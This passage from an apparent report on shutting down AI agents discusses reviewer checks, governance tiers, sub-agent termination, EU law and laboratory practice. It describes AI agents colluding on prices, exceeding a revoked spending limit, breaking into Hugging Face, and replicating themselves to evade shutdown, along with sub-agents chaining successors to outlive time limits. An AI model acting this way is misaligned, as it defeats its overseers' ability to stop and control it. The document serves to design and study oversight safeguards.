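At the last stage, the engineers may approve terminations without checking them. Suppose the group requests 20 terminations a month, two of them for healthy agents. Engineers who catch 90% of these mistakes would terminate about one healthy agent every five months. If they caught only 20%, they would terminate about eight in the same period.

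Reid and colleagues suggest testing reviewers by inserting cases with known errors. A few cases are not enough, because reviewers who catch only half of all errors have a 12.5% chance of catching three out of three, but only a 0.1% chance of catching ten out of ten. The company should use realistic cases and insert them when reviewers are busy, when real mistakes are most likely to get through.

Finally, the company has to decide whether G returns or stays paused if the engineers don't answer, which may happen. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious security alarms favours stopping when in doubt. This makes sense for an agent that can change payment records, but an attacker who knew the rule could accuse healthy agents at night and keep them paused until morning. For an agent that writes product descriptions, it may be better to let the pause expire.

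### When agents belong to different organisations

So far one company has owned all seven agents and the systems they use. If an outside contractor ran G, the company could block G from its code but couldn't terminate G's process. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes three tiers according to the rules that bind the agents:

- **Singular governance:** one organisation controls every agent.
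- **Federated governance:** several organisations run their own agents under shared rules, which they agree among themselves or accept from a platform such as a marketplace.
- **Open environments:** agents meet on public infrastructure, and no central authority governs them all.

Applied to G, the tiers divide the authority like this:

| What someone might revoke | Singular | Federated | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
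| G's access to the shop's code | The company | The company | The company |
| G's place in a shared environment | The company | The platform, or the members under their agreement | Each platform, but only for itself |
| G's identity credential | The company | The shared identity system | Its issuer, if it has one |
| G's process | The company | The contractor | Whoever runs G |

A company can move to another tier without noticing. Its customer-service agent may be under singular governance while it talks to people, but it no longer is when a customer sends an agent instead. Reid and colleagues add that even teams within one business can count as separate organisations if they have different interests or answer to different managers.

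Under federated governance, an agent's owner may not want to stop it. Reid and colleagues describe sellers' agents that learn to raise prices together in an online marketplace without being told to. The sellers profit at their customers' expense, so they have little reason to intervene. The marketplace can detect the matching price rises and automatically suspend the agents from trading, but it can't terminate them, and they may continue to trade elsewhere.

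The shared rules therefore need to specify who can suspend an agent, on what evidence, and how its owner can appeal. Each organisation keeps its own logs, so the contractor may reject the company's account of what G did. The report recommends a shared log that nobody can secretly alter, in which each organisation signs the records of its own agents. The contractor's signature would show that it stands by its record, but the record could still be false.

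Voting is also riskier when the voters compete. Three sellers could all gain by voting to shut down a cheaper rival. Giving each organisation one vote would at least prevent the one with the most agents from deciding alone.

Even that rule is hard to apply in an open environment, where an agent's owner may be unknown. Reid and colleagues report that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners. That averages 88 agents per known owner, far more than needed to win a vote among seven.

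Withdrawing an agent's credential is difficult too, because there is no reliable way to notify everyone who might accept it. Credentials that expire quickly reduce the problem, as short leases do, but according to the report they work less well for agents that run for a long time. A ban from one platform has an even narrower effect. The AI Village's ban on o3, for example, applied only there.

Harm can also spread through tools and registries that many platforms share, and then no single operator can stop it. Financial exchanges have circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when prices move too fast. Reid and colleagues point out that no organisation has brought operators together to build something similar for agents across platforms. It is also unclear whether an operator that halted everyone's agents would be legally protected if the halt caused losses.

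Shutting down an agent may not cancel what it has already agreed to. In an example from the report, a buyer authorises its agent to spend $20,000, realises it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit during the negotiation. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Because the seller's agent has accepted, the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process. A second check just before the deal would have stopped the agent, and a cooling-off period would have given the buyer time to cancel.

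### Stopping an agent's sub-agents

Stopping G may leave its sub-agents running. Even if every agent passes the shutdown signal to those it started, a few lost signals can leave whole branches active. Suppose G started three sub-agents, each of them started three more, and each of those started another three, for a total of 39 sub-agents. If each signal has a 1% chance of getting lost, and an agent that doesn't receive the signal can't pass it on, then on average about one of the 39 will keep running.

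A time limit stops these agents, but only if sub-agents can't extend it. If every new agent got a new 30-minute limit, an agent could start a successor just before its time ran out, and the chain could continue forever. A sub-agent's deadline should therefore never be later than its parent's. The platform could also keep a list of all sub-agents and stop them directly, without relying on each one to pass on the shutdown signal.

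Reid and colleagues also recommend limits on the number of sub-agents running at once, how often they use outside services, and the resources they consume. These limits reduce the harm a stray sub-agent can do, but they don't stop the sub-agent itself.

Isolating G would achieve very little if G lost its write access but could start a sub-agent that had it. Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing permissions at each step, so that a sub-agent never has more than its task requires. When the platform isolates G, it should also withdraw any permissions G passed on, but not those a sub-agent received from C.

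What the company can do about the remaining sub-agents depends on where they run:

- On its own systems, it can terminate them.
- On a partner's systems, it can withdraw its own permissions and ask the partner to stop them.
- In an open environment, it may not know where they are.

The extreme case is rogue replication, in which an agent copies itself, obtains computing power and evades shutdown. Reid and colleagues note that nobody could enforce a shutdown everywhere once such agents had spread. Others might still trace the copies' actions back to the company that started the first one. The company can best protect itself beforehand by limiting spending and the number of agents, or by using a model that isn't capable enough to replicate.

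### What EU law requires

The most direct legal duty to let people stop an AI system is in the EU's AI Act. *Article 14*, the Act's provision on human oversight, covers high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can monitor them, override their output, and halt them in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

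If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must separately confirm each identification before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum authorities. The rule covers decisions based on the system's output, so it doesn't require two people to agree before stopping the system.

Article 14 requires people to have the power to stop a system, but it doesn't reserve that power for them, so a peer or supervisor could still pause an agent. It also refers to stopping "the system" without mentioning individual agents in a group. A company might therefore comply with a single button that stops all seven agents, though a button that stops only G would interrupt much less work.

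In its original wording, the European Commission's *Article 26* also requires companies that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A company that has reason to believe that using the system as instructed could create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. An engineer who may only send a complaint to a supervisor agent would probably not have the necessary authority.

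These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the dates back:

| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems with uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems covered by product-safety laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already in use before the relevant date are generally covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change. The seven agents that maintain the shop's software would probably not count as high-risk, so the company would have no duty under Article 14 even after 2027.

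The regulation also strengthens the EU's AI Office, an authority further outside the group. The office can order the operators it supervises to correct a violation and fine them up to 5% of their average daily income or turnover for each day they don't comply. But it must first send the operator its preliminary findings and then allow a reasonable time to comply. That procedure can force a company to fix its shutdown controls, but it's far too slow to stop G before noon.

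Newstex's *From simulation to reality* reports that two members of the US Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, have introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down models it considers too dangerous. The company would still have to carry out the shutdown.

### Government guidance and laboratory practice

Government guidance on agents is broader than these legal duties, but it isn't binding. US and Australian security agencies published joint guidance on 1 May 2026. According to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, the guidance recommends building in security controls from the start and giving agents lower-risk tasks first. The seven agents, for example, would write product descriptions before getting access to payments.

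The Australian government report of August 2026 is more specific about shutdown, and makes proposals for human reviewers, sub-agents and shared environments. But Reid and colleagues present these as options, and leave each organisation to weigh their cost against the risks of its own system. Publishing the report doesn't commit the Australian government to any of them.

OpenAI has changed its practice since its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety* reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, for new models while it strengthened and tested its research systems and extended its monitoring. People made that decision for the whole programme, whereas an automatic shutdown mechanism stops one agent without waiting for a person to decide.

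The plan in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes limiting what agents can reach, running regular automated security tests, and improving monitoring and alerts. Limiting access doesn't depend on anyone deciding to shut an agent down. If G had never had access to payment records, the company would have had more time to find out what G was doing.

OpenAI has also automated part of the response. The monitor pauses long-running sessions, and alarms page the company's security teams. This is close to the graded design for the seven agents, except that a monitor outside the group triggers the first pause, so no agent has to report another.
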